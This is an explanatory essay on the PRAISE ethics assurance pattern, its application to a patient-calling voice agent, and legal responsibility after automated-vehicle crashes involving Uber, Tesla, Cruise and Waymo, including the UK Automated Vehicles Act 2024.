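PRAISE, short for "principles-based ethics assurance", is an argument pattern, a reusable template that a company fills in for its own system. Its main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define a use as ethically acceptable if none of the people affected could reasonably reject it.

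The definition comes from the social contract tradition, particularly the work of T. M. Scanlon. Only reasonable objections count, because people will always object to something. A reasonable objector seeks terms that others with the same aim could also accept. A passenger may dislike waiting behind a cyclist for half a minute, but the cyclist has a much stronger objection to a policy that lets taxis frighten her every day. On this view, the passenger could not reasonably reject a policy of waiting.

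Whoever writes an assurance case first records what kind of benefit each affected group receives, how likely the benefit is and how much it matters, and then plans how to monitor it. Porter and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A company that expects its taxis to reduce air pollution would therefore need to measure whether they do.

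The author does the same for harms, which include injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, biased software and loss of work, so the cyclist's fright would count. The claim is only that the system causes no *unjustified* harm, because almost any useful activity puts someone at some risk.

The next argument is about human autonomy. The system should not manipulate or deceive people, and it should respond to considerations they would endorse. A lone passenger at night, for instance, might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People also need a way to stop or avoid a malfunctioning vehicle, and a chance to give or refuse informed consent. Where asking everyone is impractical, Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may consent on people's behalf. A cyclist who cannot avoid meeting taxis has to rely on the regulator, so the regulator's independence from the company matters a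 great deal.

Transparency supports all of these arguments. Porter and colleagues borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which require information to be true, relevant, sufficient but not excessive, and easy to understand. A company that answered a cyclist's complaint with 3,000 pages of sensor logs would break at least the last two rules.

The justice argument combines the results and directly supports the main claim. The author has to show that no group has an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing risk without any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. A team of specialists and affected people, or their representatives, then discusses the remaining trade-offs. They compare their judgements about particular problems with general principles and practical facts, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result,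 a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop the richest participants from dominating.

### Where the robotaxi argument fails

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table lists the main groups and how Porter and colleagues' rules on consent apply to each.

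| Group | Benefits | Risks | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Can agree when booking, if they know the risks |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and residents | Fewer injuries, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, filming, software that detects some people less well | Cannot opt out, so a regulator would have to consent for them |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | None |
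| Workers who build and run the taxis | Wages | Exploitation in the supply chain | Depends on their working conditions |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial loss, lawsuits, damage to reputation | Choose to offer the service |

The argument fails for the human taxi drivers, who bear a risk and receive nothing in return. The company would have to offer them something, such as retraining or new jobs. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deploying the taxis would be unacceptable if the company could not remove this problem.

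This failure is easy to see only because the drivers have their own row. Porter and colleagues' list of people at risk groups the drivers with pedestrians and residents, who do benefit. If a company kept that grouping, it could report that the group as a whole gains from the service. A group called "other road users" could hide the effect on cyclists in the same way. A reviewer should check how the company divided people into groups before considering its conclusions about fairness.

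The rule may also be too strict. Businesses often lose customers to a better competitor, and few people think the competitor owes them compensation. A city that licenses a fleet likely to eliminate a whole occupation can still reasonably ask for retraining. But losing income to competition is different from being put in physical danger, and the pattern would be more convincing if it treated the two differently.

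Porter and colleagues also ask whether the analysis should include the miners who extract a vehicle's raw materials, the people who label images to train its software, and future generations. They worry that leaving these people out to keep the work manageable would be wilful short-sightedness. A city licensing taxis has little control over a foreign mine, but it could at least require the company to state whom it left out.

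### A voice agent for patients

In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to a real system for the first time. The system, Dora, made by Ufonia, telephones patients after routine treatment such as cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who should speak to a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. Three researchers from York and three Ufonia staff worked through the pattern in four workshops, listing benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and the developer.

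The evidence about patients was good. In one study, an eye specialist assessed patients without knowing Dora's decisions. Dora identified 94% of those the specialist thought needed attention and cleared 86% of the others. In another study, 742 patients completed a call, and 445 of them then needed no appointment with a clinician. In a survey, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10. The developer had also analysed how the system could fail.

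The evidence about clinicians was much weaker. Dora might free them from repetitive calls, or leave them with only the difficult cases and exhaust them sooner. Trainees could lose the chance to practise on simple cases. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little say, yet a clinician might get the blame if Dora makes a mistake. Clinicians could keep more control if they were able to intervene during calls, but this would lose much of the benefit of a system that can call 80 patients at once.

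The team also looked at patients who cannot use Dora, such as those who don't speak English. These patients may get worse care, though they could gain indirectly from the clinicians' extra time. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four weeks. Suggestions from the workshops included letting patients choose a human caller and having hospitals clarify who is responsible for errors.

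Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that the case was incomplete. They had not yet involved patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators, so some of the people whose consent was in doubt had not taken part. They left out environmental harm, and they wanted a comparison with the safety of calls made by humans. They also had no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a clinician's professional development. They found no group that clearly bore risk without benefit, but their conclusion on role combinations assumed that the limits on autonomy were acceptable, which was still in dispute. The exercise worked well for finding neglected problems, but it did not establish that using Dora was ethically acceptable.

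### The BIG argument and other recent work

PRAISE has since become part of a larger framework called BIG, which stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The University of York's page *The BIG Argument* describes how the framework combines PRAISE with the university's methods for assuring autonomous systems and machine learning. Habli and colleagues put the ethics argument at the top, an argument about the safety of the whole system below it, and arguments about individual AI models at the bottom.

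A company could use these layers to connect a moral claim to particular tests. For example, it might claim that wheelchair users face no more risk from its taxis than other pedestrians do. At the system level, the company might show that the taxi slows down whenever its identification of an object is uncertain. At the model level, it would need enough wheelchair users in its test data and a separate detection rate for them. If that rate were low, engineers could trace the problem up to the fairness claim and see that it was also in doubt.

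Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements. They suggest one that was used for a robot that helps people dress at home. Designers and stakeholders translate values such as privacy and dignity into rules, for example that the robot should close the curtains before someone undresses. Software tools can encode these rules, but the rules may conflict. For instance, the robot might need to open the curtains so that a support team can see that a user has fallen.

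Another method, *E-LENS* (2025), builds the assurance case from users' ethical requirements, evidence and validation. This could work well for a dressing robot, whose user is the person most at risk, but it is a poor starting point for a self-driving taxi, because the cyclists it could hit are not its users.

Safety cases have also spread to the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Habli and colleagues criticise this work for focusing almost exclusively on large-scale dangers, such as criminals using a model to make biological weapons. If a taxi company builds its software on a general-purpose model, it will still have to show how the model affects people on the street.

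The University of York presents Dora as its example of PRAISE in use. No robotaxi company appears to have published an assurance case based on PRAISE.

### Whether to believe the argument

A company that writes its own case has a financial interest in the conclusion. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* reports a concern that asking people to build an argument *for* safety encourages them to defend a decision they have already made. Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues cite the review that drew attention to this danger after a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006.

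The best safeguard is an independent reviewer whose job is to find defeaters. The city should choose the reviewer, even if the company pays, and should guarantee access to raw complaints and test results. Without that access, the reviewer can only judge whether the company's account is consistent. ISO 39003's ethics assessment is less independent because the assessor may be an employee. In the Dora study, the developer's staff contributed knowledge that outsiders lacked, but a hospital would still need someone else to check the result.

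Even an honest author may have little evidence about fairness or respect. Porter and colleagues say that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure psychological harm, limits on autonomy or non-financial benefits. Habli and colleagues also acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, even in established industries.

Involving the people affected would help, since cyclists know better than engineers how a close pass feels. But a consultation attracts people who have time and strong views. Confident commuters might accept a gap that would keep a nervous beginner off the road, and someone who has already given up cycling because of the taxis may never hear about the meeting. The company should look for the people a consultation misses and record any remaining uncertainty, instead of turning the answers it has into a fairness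 score.

An argument can also be logically valid and still rest on a moral premise that many people reject:

1. A fleet is ethically acceptable if it reduces total road deaths.
2. This fleet reduces them.
3. So this fleet is ethically acceptable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence for the reduction could be excellent, but anyone who objects to the hypothetical fleet that kills more pedestrians while saving lives overall will reject the first premise. PRAISE replaces that premise with one about fair distribution, which a consequentialist could reject, and testing cannot settle this disagreement.

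Porter and colleagues also discuss Luke Munn's criticism that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. An assurance case addresses the first two complaints reasonably well, because its author has to define the terms and connect them to design decisions. It addresses the third, the lack of enforcement, only if a public authority can refuse a licence.

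The authority should require the company to list its moral premises separately and in plain words, and hold a public hearing on them before it decides. Few residents could check an analysis of braking distances, but most could say whether they accept some extra pedestrian deaths in exchange for many fewer occupant deaths.

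## Who answers after a crash

At a city licensing hearing, residents can challenge a company's moral premises before anyone is hurt. After a crash, investigators, prosecutors, juries and regulators must decide who answers for it. They reached very different results in four American cases.

| Case | Type of system | Who faced a penalty | Duty beyond safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | Automated driving, on test with a safety driver | The safety driver | Not to experiment carelessly on people who never agreed to take part |
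| Tesla, Florida, 2019 | Driver assistance (level 2) | The company, after the driver had settled | Not to encourage drivers to rely on a system too much |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Automated driving, nobody on board | The company | Honesty with regulators |
| Waymo, California, 2026 | Automated driving | The company, through its permit | Respect for road crews and for police directing traffic |

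### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental ADS hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel. Her job was to supervise the system and take over if it made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second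 delay before emergency braking to avoid braking for false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and little supervision of its test drivers. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and mentioned that Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

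Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. No court examined the company's decision to test a system that could not anticipate jaywalkers on a street where people jaywalk.

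### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which dragged her about six metres. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman and Widen write that the company tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to show a video of the crash rather than describe it. They played the video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The law firm found poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but no deliberate plan to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report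 to influence an investigation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. All three penalties were for what Cruise had told officials or failed to tell them, not for the dragging.

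Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, little for a company of its size. Losing its permit and the public's confidence hurt it far more. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The victim settled separately for between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports.

The silence attracted more punishment than the injury, which is defensible even though it may seem wrong. Engineers could correct the design error that caused the dragging once they knew about it, but an agency that receives false reports cannot tell which vehicles to stop.

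### The Tesla verdict in Florida

In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's Autopilot was on, but it is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was still the driver. He was pressing the accelerator, which stopped the system from braking for the intersection.

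The financial news site Parameter reports that in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. The jury assigned the other 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury thought Autopilot's design and the way Tesla introduced it had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

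Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla later argued that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). The Chamber, a business association, filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the verdict. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to do the same, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). That limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

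The jury's reasoning implies a duty that a crash test would miss. A company must not give people the impression that a car can look after itself, because some of them will then stop paying attention. Buyers who lost money rather than a relative have found this duty harder to enforce. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 an appeals court broke up a class action by Tesla owners who said the company had deceived them about self-driving. The court saw no proof that all of them had read the same statement on Tesla's website, and it did not decide whether the statement was true.

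Many cases never reach a jury. In 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more capable assistance system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). The crash had also led to a federal defect investigation. A settlement can spare a family years in court, but the public must then rely on investigators to explain the crash.

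### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, before anyone was hurt. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Three had just driven into a closure on Highway 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to drive past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

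NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own account, describes six of the company's vehicles driving past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

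The DMV changed the terms of Waymo's permit and did not fine the company. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then took its vehicles off freeways in every market, although the order covers only California. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) explains that Waymo must prove its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return. In late November Waymo issued two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned vehicles' failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault that new software had already corrected. The other concerned the closed lanes, and so far the only remedy is to stay off freeways.

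A federal investigation raises the same doubt about whether Waymo's corrections last. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The problem therefore continued, though the update may still have helped, since Waymo has had almost a year of driving since then, with a growing fleet.

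None of this contradicts Waymo's low injury rate, and the company reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But road workers behind a row of cones depend on drivers to treat the cones as a barrier. The state was right not to wait for an injury, because by November Waymo knew about the danger and had already tried once to remove it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

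One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Afterwards, many people focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when they had no reliable speed readings.

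The Tempe case fits this pattern best. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, and Uber had left Vasquez to do it alone. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear instruction to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But she was the only person convicted, and it was unjust that nobody who designed the software or her job was prosecuted.

In Florida, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but not all of it. Sometimes, though, the nearest human is the main cause of a crash and not a scapegoat. When a Tesla hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

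The Cruise and Waymo vehicles had no driver to blame, and the companies faced the consequences. But full automation may not end the problem of blaming the nearest human, who could be working remotely. Waymo's July recall included changes that let its remote assistance staff do more when a vehicle enters a freeway construction zone. If a remote assistant gives bad advice after looking at a camera image for four seconds, the company could be tempted to call the accident human error. Investigators should ask how many vehicles that person was helping, what was on the screen and how long they had to decide.

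### Suing the company

Most injured people want compensation, and they usually seek it through negligence or product liability claims. The cyclist who fell when a taxi passed close to her could try either.

A negligence claim is about how someone behaved, so the cyclist's best evidence that the company broke its duty of care would be the complaints that the manager read and ignored. But those are in the company's files, and she may not know they exist until her lawyers persuade a court to order their release.

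In a product liability claim, the injured person must show that the taxi had a defect and that the defect caused her injury. Sartor and colleagues distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect might be a badly fitted radar on one taxi, a design defect might be a planner that leaves too little room, and a warning defect might be a manual that exaggerates what the system can do. The plaintiffs in Florida relied on design and warning defects.

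Courts have several tests for a defective design. They may compare it with the state of the art, ask whether a safer alternative was available, or ask what users could reasonably expect. The last test does little for the cyclist, because she isn't a user of the taxi, and its passengers may expect a quick journey. She would do better to argue that a wider gap was available and would have delayed the passenger by only half a minute.

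The Chamber of Commerce objects that the Florida verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Companies need to know what the law expects of them, and a jury looking back at one terrible crash may underestimate what a feature would cost across millions of cars. But an industry's usual practice cannot be the limit of its duties. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radio receivers, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though this was not yet the general custom. If every taxi company left cyclists 80 centimetres of space, a cyclist should still be able to argue that this was too little.

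### Holding the ADS to a driver's duty

Sartor and colleagues propose a simpler standard, under which a machine that replaces a human driver would have the same duty of care as the driver. Its manufacturer or programmers would be liable if it performed worse than a careful human would have in the same conditions. At levels 4 and 5, a user would be liable only in limited circumstances, such as after asking the system to disengage.

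The cyclist's case would then be much easier to make. She could show the court a video of the pass and ask whether a careful driver would have done the same on a wet street. She would not need the company's emails or an expert on planning software. The company could use the same video in its defence if she had swerved for no reason.

The proposal also covers accidents that happen despite good engineering. Suppose the company tested its software thoroughly, but a rare combination of reflections makes a taxi drive through a red light. The company may have taken all reasonable care, so an ordinary negligence claim could fail. A claim based on a driver's duty would succeed, because careful drivers stop at red lights. This fills the responsibility gap for compensation, although the engineers would still not deserve blame.

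Courts already judge drivers mainly by comparing what they did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a learner who tries her hardest and still drives badly can be negligent. A judge can make the same comparison for a taxi without believing that the taxi was thinking, and the company would have to pay. One objection is that negligence means carelessness, which requires a mind. Sartor and colleagues themselves note that only humans can be careless in this sense, but a court can make the comparison without finding carelessness.

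A more practical difficulty is that the maker may not be at fault. An operator might have left the sensors dirty or sent the taxi down a street the maker had said to avoid. The cyclist cannot work out which of them failed, so the law could let her claim from the maker and leave the maker to recover the money from the operator.

### The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has gone further than most countries in deciding these questions before the vehicles arrive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Some vehicles have a person at the controls who may have to take over, and the Act calls this person the user-in-charge. The user-in-charge generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the vehicle gives them enough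 warning. A vehicle without a user-in-charge, such as a driverless taxi, also needs a licensed operator.

This protects people from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it would not have helped McGee or Vasquez, the two Americans who took the blame. Autopilot is driver assistance, so McGee would still have counted as the driver. Vasquez was supervising a prototype that no authority had approved to drive itself. The protection begins only once a system is authorised, but test drivers are the people most likely to be watching a system that fails. A country that wants to protect them has to regulate their hours and working conditions.

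The Act also addresses Cruise's failing by making it a crime for a company to give the authorities false or misleading safety information or to withhold information it should have supplied. The penalties are heavier if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone, and responsible managers can be prosecuted as well as the company. Other sections restrict marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself.

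An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If a self-driving vehicle causes an accident, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

| Route | What the cyclist must prove | Main drawback for her |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused her injury | The evidence is in the company's files |
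| Product liability | A defect in the taxi caused her injury | She needs expensive experts |
| A driver's duty applied to the ADS | A careful driver would not have passed her like that | Few legal systems clearly allow it |
| British insurance rule | The taxi caused the accident while driving itself | Nobody has to explain the decision to pass |

The insurance rule is the most helpful one for someone who has been injured, but it applies only if there is injury or damage. A cyclist who stayed upright could only complain to the regulator, which can penalise a company whose vehicles do not drive as they should. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how willing the regulator will be to use these powers over conduct that injures no one.

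### Records of the pass

A negligence or product liability claim usually depends on knowing why the taxi passed when it did. Under the other two routes, a court or an insurer still needs to know what the taxi did and whether it caused the fall. Conventional crash recorders are little help, because US rules require them to save data only when an airbag goes off or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A taxi that hits a cyclist may slow by less than 1 km/h, and one that startles her into falling does not change speed.

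A company therefore needs to save data whenever someone falls near a taxi, brakes sharply or complains later. To reconstruct the close pass, an investigator would need to know:

- whether a person or the ADS was driving, and what anyone did with the controls
- what the sensors recorded and how the software classified it
- what gap the planner predicted, and which other manoeuvres it rejected
- which version of the software was running, and who had approved its minimum gap
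- what remote staff saw and did
- what complaints the company had received, and how it had responded

Sensor data would show only that the gap was 90 centimetres, while the last item would show that a manager had been told this was too small.

A vague explanation can hide the decision that matters. In its July filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the freeway incidents to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers, did not recognise the closed area, or both. A vehicle that does not recognise the cones has a perception problem. If it recognises them and drives between them anyway, somebody gave the cones too low a priority, and that person's reasons deserve examination. A useful record would show which failure occurred in each incident.

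Rule-based software makes this easier. In Sartor and colleagues' system, a vehicle can log the rules it applied and convert them back into readable English, so investigators can examine its decisions on the same grounds as a human driver's. An end-to-end AI model has no such list of rules, and any explanation it produces in words may sound sensible without describing what caused the manoeuvre. Investigators can test such an explanation by replaying the recorded scene with one detail changed. If the company says the taxi passed because the cyclist had moved towards the kerb, investigators can put her back in the middle of the lane and see whether the taxi still passes.

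The company should not be the only one with access to the crash data. In the Florida case, Tesla said for years that it did not have detailed data from the crash, according to the *Washington Post*. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes. Tesla's lawyers said that the company had made a mistake and hidden nothing. Either way, most injured cyclists could not afford such an expert. On the day of a crash, a regulator should be able to order the company to preserve its data and to give the injured person a copy of the part that concerns her. Because these recordings also show passers-by, the company should delete the rest after a fixed period that is long enough for people to complain.

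### A duty of candour

A duty of candour is a duty to volunteer important information, even when it is embarrassing. Hospitals in England have had one since 2014. If treatment goes seriously wrong, they must tell the patient what happened and apologise. Cruise would have broken a similar duty even if everything it told regulators had been true, because it knew about the dragging and let them find out for themselves.

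The usual objection is that companies will investigate their mistakes less thoroughly if their findings can be used against them. Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from assigning blame, and Britain's Act creates inspectors for self-driving vehicles who work in the same way. Penalties should also be smaller for a company that reports a dangerous fault promptly than for one that waits to be caught, and the difference has to be large enough to outweigh the harm from bad publicity.

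The taxi company owes candour to the injured cyclist as well as to the regulator. It should tell her that others had complained about the same gap, who decided to keep it, and what the company has now changed. She might use this to sue, but without it she would probably go on thinking that she fell because she was a nervous rider.
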